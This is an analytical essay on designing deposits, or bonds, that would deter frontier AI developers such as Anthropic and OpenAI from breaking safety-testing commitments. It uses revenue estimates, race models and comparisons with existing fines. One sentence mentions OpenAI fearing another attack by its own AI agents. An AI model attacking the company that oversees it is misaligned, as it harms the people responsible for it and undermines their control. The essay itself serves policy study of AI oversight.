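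The rise in Anthropic's shares on the day of the announcement is poor evidence that delays cost a developer nothing. The shares opened about 7% higher and closed up 15.9%. Tech Trenches notes that MSCI, which compiles share indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, so funds that track them had to buy. Nolan reports rumours over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Investors who had read the prospectus also knew about a delay of more than a month before the shares began trading.

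The effect on revenue will take longer to appear, because Anthropic still had new products to sell after releasing Claude Opus 5.5 in September and further models in November. A model whose training starts in January instead of November will go on sale later, so the lost sales will fall in 2027, when many other things will also have changed.

The third quarter of 2026 is better evidence of what falling behind costs a developer. Mowshowitz attributes part of Anthropic's slower growth to customers liking its models less while OpenAI's improved, though he also mentions claims that demand is seasonal. If Anthropic had repeated its second-quarter growth of 145%, its revenue would have been about $28 billion instead of $17 billion. Few companies could keep up that rate, so most of the $11 billion difference probably had other causes. If weaker models accounted for a tenth of it, they cost Anthropic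 nearly $0.4 billion a month, or about 7% of its revenue. That is between the low and middle values of u.

The delays that developers accepted are weaker evidence of the size of the gain than Ørsted's decision to pay and cancel its wind farm. A developer that chooses to wait must expect to lose less by waiting than by going ahead, but nobody knows how much it expected to lose by going ahead. After July, OpenAI had reason to fear another attack by its own agents and the reaction of regulators, so it might have paused even if the pause cost it several billion dollars.

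Anthropic's motives are also disputed. Amodei says the company has many times given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz agrees that the choices Amodei lists, including the Mythos delay, came at substantial cost, but thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them.

### Short leads, falling prices and lost trust

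TechCentral.ie reports that none of the paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has kept the top position for long. It also cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that models anyone can download trail closed ones by only about four months on average. Amodei believes American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A month's lead might therefore seem worth little, since a rival will soon catch up.

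A short lead limits the total gain from avoiding a delay, but makes each month a larger share of it. Suppose a new model would earn an extra $500 million a month for four months, until a rival launched, so that its lead was worth $2 billion. A one-month delay would cost the developer a quarter of that. A four-month delay would cost all of it, and a longer delay would cost no more by this measure. If the lead lasted two years, one month would be only a twenty-fourth of it. Short leads are therefore a good reason to doubt the highest estimates of what long delays cost, but not to treat a four-week delay as trivial.

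Falling prices also give a developer a reason to sell its model soon, because competition quickly reduces the model's value. According to Morningstar figures reported by TechCentral.ie, the price of processing a given amount of text at a given level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in October 2026, or about 15% a month. A developer that waits a month must sell the same performance for about 15% less, unless its model is still better than anything else on the market.

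Customers still pay more for models they prefer. On Vercel, a service that routes requests to many models, open models processed more than half of all text in August, up from 13% in April, yet Anthropic collected nearly two-thirds of the money spent there. This suggests that a better model can earn a lot even when cheaper ones process most of the text. It is weaker evidence of how much of that income depends on releasing a month earlier.

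A breach could also drive customers away. Suppose one of Anthropic's five largest customers would leave for six months if someone discovered the breach. An average customer in that group brings in about $280 million a month, so at a 60% margin Anthropic would lose about $1 billion in profit. If the chance of discovery is 80%, the expected loss is $0.8 billion, two-thirds of the middle estimate of the gain from releasing a month early.

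Amodei argues that market forces reward good practices more strongly than people realise. He tells new recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. If he is right, a developer that broke a well-known promise would find it harder to hire. But he has an interest in believing this. The practices he describes also spread because they help a company compete for staff, so his argument is harder to apply to a ten-week delay that loses customers to a rival.

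Customers may not punish a company for a change they barely notice. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (Obsolete, May 2025) reported that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 without meeting a requirement it had set itself in 2023. Anthropic disputed this. Either way, its revenue in the 12 months to September 2026 was about 13 times that of the previous 12 months. Most buyers had probably never heard of the requirement, but it would be hard to miss a trustee announcing that a developer had forfeited billions of dollars. The resulting loss of trust might make a bond somewhat more effective, but officials could not safely rely on it to justify a smaller bond.

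### Why the average gain is too low a target

For most releases, keeping a promise to finish safety tests may cost the developer nothing. Suppose it makes ten releases under the same commitment. In nine of them, the tests finish before the product is ready, so the developer gains nothing by skipping them. In the tenth, the tests overrun by a month while a rival prepares to launch, and releasing early is worth $8.3 billion. The average gain is $830 million, and a bond sized to that average would be about $1.1 billion. This would be more than enough for the nine releases where the developer has no reason to cheat, but only a tenth of what is needed for the one where it does.

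The tenth model may well also be the most dangerous. Anthropic said in April that Mythos was too dangerous for the public, and customers would presumably have paid for the abilities that made it dangerous. A model that finds flaws in software is useful both to people who repair them and to people who exploit them. A sharp improvement can therefore make a model both more valuable and more dangerous, and the tests are also more likely to find problems that take weeks to fix.

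Financial deadlines can raise the gain further. In Sharma's example, a safety team asks for more testing when the company has already promised delivery, reserved computing capacity and set a revenue target for the quarter. Missing the target might also reduce managers' pay. The managers deciding whether to break the safety commitment could then gain from doing so even if the company would not. A bond that the company forfeits might not deter them unless the board made them share the loss.

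Developers can also change a commitment before it becomes expensive to keep. The requirement that Obsolete described came from Anthropic's safety framework, its published rules on which safeguards it would apply as its models grew more capable. In 2023, the company promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time it reached the third. Keeping this promise cost nothing until Anthropic had a third-level model, Claude Opus 4, to sell. A spokesperson said the 2023 version was outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current rules did define the capabilities that would require the fourth level, although they lacked the detailed warning tests it had originally promised.

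That revision came seven months before the release, so this is not a clear case of a company dropping a promise at the last moment. A more important change followed in the third version of the framework. According to a list by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, which Mowshowitz reproduces, that version abandoned Anthropic's commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Those commitments were costly, and the gain from escaping them was growing with the company's revenue.

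A bond could not stop this if the developer were free to rewrite the terms. The developer could keep the promise while the gain was small, revise it when the gain became large, and get its deposit back without ever breaching it. The contract therefore has to fix the wording when the developer pays the deposit, and allow changes only with the agreement of someone who does not profit from the release.

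## How does the gain depend on what rival developers do?

In the running example, a developer gains $2 billion by releasing its model four weeks early while its rivals keep testing theirs. If a rival has already released early, the same breach keeps the developer from falling behind instead of giving it a lead. That could be worth more or less than $2 billion, and the bond has to outweigh the gain in both cases.

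Suppose two developers have each promised ten weeks of tests. The table shows the profits they would make over the following year, in billions of dollars, with the developer's own first and its rival's second.

| | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | 10, 10 | 6, 12 |
| Developer releases early | 12, 6 | 9, 9 |

If the rival waits, the developer gains $2 billion by releasing early. If the rival releases early, the developer gains $3 billion by doing the same, earning $9 billion instead of $6 billion. Without bonds, both will therefore release early and earn $9 billion each. They would have earned $10 billion each by waiting, because releasing together gives neither a lead and both pay for a rushed launch. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The outcome is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither developer could do better by changing only its own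 choice.

Now suppose both developers post bonds. If q is 0.8 and f is 0.05, as before, a breach raises a developer's expected loss by 75% of its bond.

| Bond posted by each | Net gain from breach if rival waits | Net gain from breach if rival releases early | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.0 billion | $3.0 billion | Both release early |
| $3.2 billion | −$0.4 billion | $0.6 billion | Both wait, or both release early |
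| $4.4 billion | −$1.3 billion | −$0.3 billion | Both wait |

With bonds of $3.2 billion, each developer prefers to wait if it expects the other to wait, but will release early if it thinks the other is more than 40% likely to do so. With a bond above $4 billion, waiting is better whatever the rival does, so neither developer needs to trust the other. The designer should therefore size the bond to the larger of the two gains.

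Taking the lead can bring a larger gain than catching up. If the first developer to launch signs most of the year's new customers, a rival that rushes out its own model a week later might recover only $1 billion. A bond sized to the $2 billion gain from leading would then be enough in both cases.

No developer in this example would want to post a bond alone. A developer that posted $4.4 billion alone would wait while its rival released early, and would earn $6 billion instead of the $9 billion it could expect with no bonds. If both posted, each would earn $10 billion, less $220 million for the risk of wrongful forfeiture.

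### Races to be first

Real developers differ in skill, and they can cut some tests without cutting all of them. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with probability equal to its s and otherwise ends in disaster.

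A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that none of the n teams knows how skilled anyone is, itself included. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. Teams stop cutting when these effects balance:

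s × e/μ = 1/n, or equivalently s = μ/(e × n),

except that s cannot exceed 1. With five teams, full enmity and μ equal to 2, each team settles on a safety level of 0.4, so the race ends in disaster 60% of the time.

The next table applies the paper's formulas with μ still at 2, so the largest possible difference in skill counts twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| Race | No team knows anyone's skill | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
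|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity make a disaster more likely here. But when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the danger, because an unskilled and therefore reckless team is less likely to win. If skill mattered less, the risk would be higher throughout. With μ at 1, for example, the 60% in the table would become 80%.

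Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that information about the teams' skill also raises the risk. When everyone's skill is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead in skill divided by the enmity between teams, e, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is 0.3 ahead under full enmity (e = 1) therefore chooses a safety level of only 0.3. If it chose a higher level, the second team could profit by cutting its own safety and overtaking it.

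This is a reason for the monitor of a bond to certify that a developer has finished its tests but not publish the results, which would show rivals how far ahead the developer was. I would not put too much weight on this reason, because the table shows almost no difference between private and public knowledge with five teams.

The teams in the paper's model face no penalties, but a bond is simple to add. With five teams, full enmity, μ at 2 and no knowledge of anyone's skill, a team does best by cutting its safety to 0.7 if the other four take every precaution. This raises its chance of winning from 20% to 35%, and its chance of winning without a disaster from 20% to 24.5%. The gain from breach is therefore 4.5% of the value of a successful AI, and dividing by 0.75 gives a minimum bond of 6% of that value. If the other four have already cut their safety to 0.4, the gain is 4.6% and the minimum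 bond is 6.2%.

These percentages are only illustrative. The model assumes that whoever finishes first wins the whole prize, but the leading AI companies have been overtaking one another every few months and all still have customers.

### Sanctions that slow down a cheat

A second family of models shows which habits spread when developers imitate whoever is doing well. It began with *To regulate or not* (2019), and *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) added sanctions and rewards. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), by Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, then let developers choose whether to make a promise that others could enforce.

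In the paper's main example, two developers race for a prize of 10,000. A safe developer needs 100 rounds to finish. An unsafe one moves 1.5 times as fast but has a 50% chance of a setback that wipes out everything it has won. Running costs and sales in each round are small enough to ignore. If both developers are safe, they share the prize and earn 50 a round each. If only one is unsafe, it can expect 75 a round and the safe one gets nothing. If both are unsafe, each can expect 37.5. Each developer therefore does better by being unsafe, whatever its rival does, but both would earn more if both were safe than if both were unsafe.

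This conflict arises when the chance of a setback is between about 33% and 78%. Above that range, safe behaviour spreads without enforcement. Below the range, two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones, and Han and colleagues regard safety rules as over-regulation.

That conclusion does not apply to catastrophes, because the model includes only the developers' losses. Suppose a setback also caused harm to outsiders worth 100 times the prize. Unsafe development would then be better for society only if the chance of a setback were below about 0.3%, instead of 33%.

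In these models, a sanction slows a developer that cheats, and the payoffs imply a rough threshold for how severe it must be. An unsafe developer has a speed advantage of 0.5, so an outside institution must slow it by more than 0.5 for the safe developer to finish first. If the safe developer loses speed by imposing the sanction itself, the sanction must also make up for that loss.

The results fit this reasoning. When punishing slows the cheat by 1 and the punisher by 0.3, the cheat's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher wins. When it slows both by 1, the punisher stops, and Han and colleagues found that some cheats survive. With institutional sanctions, reducing the penalty from 1 to 0.5 gave weaker results in the range where safety needs enforcing. The necessary penalty depends on the advantage from cheating, as it does with a gain-sized bond.

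A commitment in this model binds a developer only if its rival commits too. In the lower part of the conflict range, the most successful strategy is to promise safety, keep the promise if the rival also promises, punish a rival that cheats, and cut corners if the rival refuses to promise. A developer that refuses to promise gains no lead over a rival that uses this strategy, and two developers that both promise do better than two that both refuse.

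A developer that releases early forfeits its bond but keeps its lead. In the two-developer table, a developer that waits while its rival releases early earns only $6 billion, even if the trustee collects the rival's whole deposit. A developer that fears being left behind therefore gets less reassurance from a bond than from a sanction that slows its rival.

### Deposits that take effect only if everyone pays

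A developer that would post a bond only if its rivals did needs a way to commit without going first. Gerber and Wichardt designed one for problems such as climate change in *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions* (2007), and published a later version as *Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions* (2009). Every player first decides whether to pay a deposit into a neutral fund. If anyone refuses, the fund returns all the deposits and nobody is bound. If everyone pays, each player gets its deposit back only if it makes its agreed contribution.

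Suppose delaying a release would cost each of five developers $4 billion. Each delay is worth $2 billion to every developer, including the one that delays, perhaps because an accident at any of them would bring harsh regulation on all. If all five delay, each gains $10 billion and gives up $4 billion, for a net gain of $6 billion. But a developer that backs out saves $4 billion and loses only the $2 billion benefit of its own delay. It gains $2 billion by free-riding, so a deposit slightly above $2 billion is enough to stop it.

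In general, if a player pays a for each unit it contributes and gets b back, and the agreed contribution is c units, the deposit must be larger than (a − b) × c. The benefit to everyone else does not affect the required deposit. This formula assumes that a player who breaches always loses its deposit. With the earlier allowance for mistakes, each of the five developers would need to post $2.67 billion.

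Paying the deposit is also safe, because the developer gets its money back if anyone else refuses. If everyone else has paid, refusing would block an agreement worth $6 billion to the developer. But if two or more developers refuse, none of them can save the agreement by paying alone, so a scheme could fail because everyone expects it to. A small administrative fee makes this worse, since a developer that expects others to refuse would lose the fee by paying.

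Gerber and Wichardt suggest dividing an ambitious goal into steps. The fund would return deposits after each step so that players could use the money for the next. Developers could replace a six-month pause with six one-month pauses, each taking effect only if everyone had kept the previous one. If one developer broke the promise in March, its rivals could resume in April, so its lead should be shorter than if they were bound until summer. A shorter lead would allow a smaller deposit, provided that the monitor discovered the breach quickly.

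Laboratory experiments support the all-or-nothing rule. Cherry and McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, had participants decide whether to join an agreement and pay a deposit before choosing how much to contribute to a common good. When the agreement took effect only if everyone joined, the groups achieved nearly all the possible gains. When it required only some of them to join, deposits were far less effective and sometimes made matters worse, probably because people held back in the hope that others would join and contribute in their place.

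In a further experiment, Cherry and McEvoy (2017), *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements*, found that deposits could help participants cooperate even when they were too small to make free-riding unprofitable. They concluded that paying in advance helps people coordinate. Many people will do their share if they believe others will, and a deposit is evidence that others will. Bonds that turn out slightly too small may therefore still help, but officials should not plan on it, because a developer could lose billions of dollars by trusting a rival, while a participant in an experiment has little to lose by trusting a stranger.

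### A rival outside the scheme

In the laboratory, everyone whose cooperation mattered could join. An AI developer may face a rival in another country, or one at home that refuses to join. If that rival releases a comparable model in week six, the bonded developers stand to make the $3 billion gain from catching up, and a $2.67 billion bond will not deter them from breaching. A $4.4 billion bond will, but they then lose customers to a company that has tested less.

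Their restraint would still reduce the danger. If each of three untested models carried a separate 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, testing two of them would cut the total chance from about 3% to 1%, assuming again that tests remove the risk. But the outsider could use its extra revenue to take the lead in the next generation of models.

An outsider matters less if it is well behind the leading companies. Epoch AI estimates that downloadable models lag by four months, so the leading companies could all wait ten weeks and still launch ahead of most of those models. An outsider as advanced as the leading companies could launch first while they waited.

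Developers' statements suggest that they take this problem seriously. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's prospectus indicates that the company will accept embedded evaluators (outsiders working inside it) but will not otherwise "pace the frontier" on its own, because it thinks the rest must happen across the industry. Its decision to postpone its latest training run until January shows that it will accept some delay alone, but a delay of weeks is a much smaller concession than an open-ended promise to go slower than its rivals.

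Amodei proposed the evaluators in his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wants them to have "employee-like access" so that they can check whether companies keep their safety commitments (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). OpenAI has backed a bill in the House of Representatives that would require such evaluators. Elon Musk has proposed that the main American developers and three or four leading Chinese ones test each other's models before release.

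Better inspection would raise the detection probability, but it would not by itself penalise a breach. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour without other tools, including a duty on companies to fix the faults testers find. A bond could supply a penalty. Chinese developers would probably not accept forfeited deposits going to the American treasury, so an international scheme would need a more neutral fund. Gerber and Wichardt mention the World Bank as a possible holder of deposits.

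### What a conditional bond would look like

A bond could depend on rivals' actions in two ways. An *entry condition* would activate the bond only after every developer on a named list had paid its deposit. An *exit condition* would end the obligation and return the deposit if another developer released a comparable model without finishing its tests.

An entry condition would test whether developers mean what they say about slowing down together. A company that says it would wait if its rivals did could deposit the money at little risk, because it would get the deposit back if they refused. Refusing would be some evidence that the company was not sincere, although it might have other objections, such as doubts about the adjudicator. However, any developer on the list could block the scheme by refusing to deposit. Leaving a reluctant company off the list would remove its veto, but the scheme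 would then not bind it.

An exit condition would protect developers from being left behind, and it could also make the first breach less profitable. If rivals with finished models could respond within a week, the first developer to breach would have a one-week head start worth about $0.5 billion, instead of a four-week head start worth $2 billion, and the minimum bond would fall to $0.67 billion. If the adjudicator took three weeks to release the rivals from their promises, the head start would be worth $1.5 billion and the minimum bond would be $2 billion. Officials could not count on either reduction, since rivals may have nothing ready to launch.

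If one breach releases every developer from the remaining tests, a single early launch in a scheme with five developers might lead to five untested models on the market instead of one. A contract could limit the damage by shortening the remaining tests instead of cancelling them, for example by keeping only the ones for biological weapons and cyberattacks. The bonded developers would lose less time to the outsider, and the most important tests would still take place.

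The contract would also have to define "comparable model" precisely, perhaps by scores on tests the parties named in advance. Otherwise a developer could cite almost any rival's launch as an excuse. If the adjudicator wrongly accepted that excuse for one in four of the breaches it would otherwise punish, q would fall from 0.8 to 0.6. The bond needed to offset a $3 billion gain would then rise from $4 billion to about $5.5 billion.

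## Can frontier developers post a bond that large?

A bond works only if the developer can afford to post it. Let W stand for the developer's *postable assets*, the most it could place with a trustee and still operate. A gain-sized bond is possible only if

M × G/(q − f) ≤ W.

Here G is the best estimate of the gain from breach, q − f is how much a breach raises the chance of forfeiture, and M is the margin for error. With M at 5.2, which covers 95% of cases, and q − f at 0.75, a $2 billion gain requires the $13.8 billion bond calculated earlier.

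A developer can therefore still be judgment-proof, but the limit depends on the gain from breach, not the harm. If officials knew the gain exactly, a $50 billion deposit would outweigh any gain up to (q − f) × W, or $37.5 billion.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI could post

Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It went public on 19 November. Its part of the proceeds was about $79.4 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and business partners including Microsoft and Nvidia bought another $26 billion of shares privately. The total is about $237 billion, before fees and Anthropic's spending since September.

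The company's market value is much larger. At $83 a share, it was about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion including shares that employees and others have the right to receive. By 3 December, the share price had reached a record $122.18, which put the value at about $1.63 trillion, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*.

Anthropic could issue new shares and deposit those instead of cash. A $13.8 billion bond would equal less than 1% of its market value. But the deposit could lose value. Anthropic's share price fell from $115.10 on the first day of trading to $73.85 six days later, which would have cut a $13.8 billion bond to $8.9 billion. The price might also drop on news of a breach, just as the trustee was trying to sell the shares. Officials would have to demand a larger deposit in shares than in cash, so the calculations below count only cash.

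Anthropic needs much of its cash to pay for computing. Published totals for its contracts differ because they count different things:

- $417 billion is the value of agreements that Anthropic had signed by the end of 2025, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026). The total rises to as much as $567 billion with the capacity that Anthropic has reserved for 2028 to 2031.
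- $518 billion is the least that Anthropic expected to spend with six partners over a decade, according to a confidential draft of its prospectus described in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. Anthropic cannot cancel about 80% of this, or must pay it whether or not it uses the capacity. Most of the rest is up to $84.5 billion for capacity from xAI, which it can largely cancel with 90 days' notice.
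- About $800 billion is a total that Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculated from the public prospectus. MarketWatch arrived at a similar $807 billion, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns that this mixes firm commitments with spending that may never happen.
- $900.9 billion is Anthropic's own total for purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, in the prospectus it revised on 10 November. Much of the spending extends to 2045, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

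The size of the bond Anthropic could post depends more on when its payments are due than on their total. Of the $900.9 billion, Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027. If it kept that much in reserve and expected no income, it could post about $167 billion. Payments will grow as suppliers deliver more equipment, and Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year after full delivery. If Anthropic also reserved that amount for a second year, it could post about $64 billion.

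OpenAI has published no prospectus, so its figures come from press reports. It had more than $100 billion in reserves at the end of September and has since raised about $15 billion of a planned $20 billion, according to Tom's Hardware France's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026). The round would value the company at $1.25 trillion. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026).

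If the new money covers the shortfall for the last three months of 2026, OpenAI will start 2027 with about $100 billion. It could then post $60 billion if it reserved $40 billion for one year, or $20 billion if it reserved another $40 billion for a second.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and short-term investments, 30 September | $131.8 billion | Over $100 billion |
| Money raised since | $105.4 billion | About $15 billion |
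| Postable assets with one year's reserve | $167 billion | $60 billion |
| Postable assets with two years' reserve | $64 billion | $20 billion |

These estimates favour OpenAI, because its reserve accounts for future revenue while Anthropic's leaves it out. But OpenAI's forecast assumes that its revenue will triple to $105 billion in 2027. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, according to Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. If revenue fell $20 billion short of the forecast and costs did not change, the $60 billion would become $40 billion.

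OpenAI's contracts are also harder to assess. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion of signed computing contracts for OpenAI, most of which have no published cancellation terms. A company needs a smaller reserve if it can cancel a contract, but without those terms outsiders cannot tell how much smaller.

Computing contracts can reduce the bond a developer can post and also increase its gain from breach. According to an opinion article in Common Dreams, Anthropic's non-cancellable contracts give it a powerful incentive not to pause, even if its own safety researchers recommend a pause. The article proposes a legal power to pause training or deployment that overrides such contracts. The incentive is weaker while Anthropic has more customers than it can serve, because it could use the capacity freed by a pause to sell its existing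 models. It would be much stronger if demand fell and the company still had to pay for machines it did not need.

### Which commitments could they back?

The next table applies the 95% margin to the middle estimates of the gain. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion, against Anthropic's $17 billion, so the table scales down OpenAI's gains from delaying or stopping in proportion. The cost of preparing a report is the same for both.

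| Commitment | Anthropic's bond | OpenAI's bond |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report or admit evaluators | $0.12 billion | $0.12 billion |
| Hold a release for one month | $8.3 billion | $4.9 billion |
| Hold a release for ten weeks | $19 billion | $11 billion |
| Stop training more capable models for six months | $83 billion | $49 billion |
| The same, if q is only 0.4 | $178 billion | $105 billion |
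| **Postable assets** | **$64 billion to $167 billion** | **$20 billion to $60 billion** |

Both companies could easily back the cheap commitment, and could also back a promise to hold a release for ten weeks. A developer with five releases a year would have about one such bond outstanding at any time. If two test programmes overlapped, OpenAI would need $22 billion, slightly more than its lower figure.

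The bond for a promise to stop training is at the edge of what the two companies can afford. Each could post it only if it kept no more than one year's reserve and monitors could detect most breaches. If the probability of detection were 0.4, neither could post it. Raising that probability to 0.8 would cut Anthropic's bond by $95 billion.

Splitting the promise into monthly ones would allow smaller bonds, but it would also leave the developer free to drop out after any month.

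These results depend on the process trigger. A harm-triggered bond for a $2 billion gain would have to be $200 billion, which neither company could post. The $13.8 billion process-triggered bond would take about 8% of Anthropic's higher figure.

A developer should not post everything it can, because a company with little spare cash has more to gain by releasing early. Suppose it puts $60 billion of its $70 billion in cash into a bond. If a four-week delay after a bad quarter would leave it unable to pay its suppliers, the gain from breach includes avoiding bankruptcy, and the bond may no longer be large enough to deter an early release. The trustee could require the developer to keep a minimum amount of cash outside the bond and report that balance every month.

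A bond could not support some promises, however much money the developer had. When Anthropic listed its shares, Amodei said it would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. The company could afford a large deposit behind that promise, but no adjudicator could identify the date Anthropic broke it.

### What would it cost to tie up the money?

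A developer cannot use the money while the trustee holds it, even if it keeps its commitments. The yearly cost is the size of the bond multiplied by the difference between the rate the developer pays for capital and the rate the deposit earns.

Anthropic's arrangement with the chip company Broadcom gives one measure of its cost of capital. Anthropic can pay some of its equipment leases with notes at 9% interest, or 13% if it misses certain revenue conditions, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026). Oracle, which is building data centres for OpenAI, borrowed $10 billion in November at 7% to 8.5%, according to ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI*.

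If capital costs 9% and the trustee pays no interest, a $13.8 billion bond costs the developer $1.24 billion a year. If the deposit earns 4%, the cost falls to $690 million a year, or about $133 million for a bond that lasts ten weeks. If the deposit earns 4% but capital costs 13%, the annual cost is back to $1.24 billion. The developer pays this whether or not it keeps the promise, so the cost adds nothing to deterrence.

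The real cost to Anthropic might be lower for now. At the end of June it had $19.3 billion in short-term investments, including money-market funds, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. A trustee could hold $13.8 billion of the same investments and pass on the interest, so Anthropic would earn what it earns today and lose only the freedom to spend the money on short notice. OpenAI would probably give up more, since it has already cut its funding target from $30 billion to $20 billion and is struggling to raise the full amount.

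The cost of capital therefore does not rule out a bond for delaying a release. An $83 billion bond for the six-month stop would cost Anthropic about $2.1 billion over that period at the same 9% and 4% rates, a substantial addition to the $12 billion the company would already lose by stopping.

### How do existing fines compare?

Three laws already allow officials to fine frontier developers for breaking safety rules, even if no harm follows. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026.

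| Law | Maximum fine | Share of Anthropic's $8.3 billion bond for one month |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.01% |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 0.01% to 0.04% |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | About 18% |

SB 53 has the right kind of trigger, because a developer can be fined for departing from its own framework. But the fine is tiny. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue averaged $1 million every eight minutes. The fine is also smaller than the low estimate of $3 million for the staff time saved by not publishing a report. It may still matter to a company that dislikes being sued by a state, but the money probably won't influence a release date.

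The European fine is much closer to the gain. If Anthropic's revenue in the fourth quarter of 2026 only matches the third, its revenue for the year will be about $50 billion, and 3% of that is $1.5 billion. This is slightly less than the $1.6 billion minimum for a one-month delay, before any margin. The actual fine could be smaller, because $1.5 billion is the maximum and the Commission must consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted. A company can also challenge the fine in court.

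The Article 101 fine is also based on the previous year's turnover, while the gain from breach grows with current sales. If a company's revenue quintuples in a year, a fine of 3% of the previous year's revenue is only 0.6% of the current year's. The fine applies only to breaches of the Act, so it would not cover a developer's separate promise to wait for a particular laboratory.

### What if winning is worth more than the company?

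The estimates of the gain so far count lost sales, customers and research time. Some developers may instead believe that whoever builds the most powerful AI first will win something far more valuable. Let P be the value of that prize and d the amount by which a breach raises the developer's chance of winning it. The gain is then d × P, and even the largest bond the developer can post will fail unless

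d × P ≤ (q − f) × W.

If the breach would decide the race, d is 1. If the prize is also worth as much as the whole company, no bond can outweigh it, because a company cannot post more than it is worth and q − f is below 1. A breach with a smaller effect on the race could still be profitable. Anthropic's largest possible bond of $167 billion can outweigh a gain of up to $125 billion. If the prize were worth $1.63 trillion, Anthropic's present market value, any breach that raised its chance of winning by more than 7.7 percentage points would be profitable. For a prize of $10 trillion, the threshold would be 1.25 points.

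A prize that large is conceivable by Anthropic's own account. Mint reports that the company effectively put its market opportunity at $40 trillion, based on the value of knowledge work done worldwide in 2025.

The evidence better supports a prize that several companies share and none keeps for long. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together account for 86% of what businesses spend on direct access to language models, with Anthropic at 55%, according to Observer. Their shares also change quickly. OpenAI's share of business spending on the two companies rose from about 20% in January to nearly 60% after it released GPT-6 in September, then fell back to the mid-30s, according to Freedom Bunker. A developer that expects to lose its lead within months has less reason to risk a deposit for it. But these figures describe today's market, and a model that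 could improve itself might make a lead last.

Many commitments also have little effect on who wins such a race. A ten-week wait before a release costs the developer sales but doesn't have to slow its next model. A promise to stop training does affect the race, and how much depends on timing.

Suppose two developers each have an even chance of winning, and a six-month lead at the finish would make victory certain. If each month of lead counts equally, a developer that secretly trains through a one-month pause raises its chance of winning by about eight percentage points. With a $1.63 trillion prize, that increase is worth about $136 billion, slightly more than the largest bond Anthropic could post would outweigh. But if the finish is years away and the rival will recover nine-tenths of the lost ground by then, the gain is $13.6 billion, and a bond of about $18 billion would be enough, or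 $94 billion with the 95% margin. The same pause is therefore much harder to enforce near the end of a race than at the beginning.

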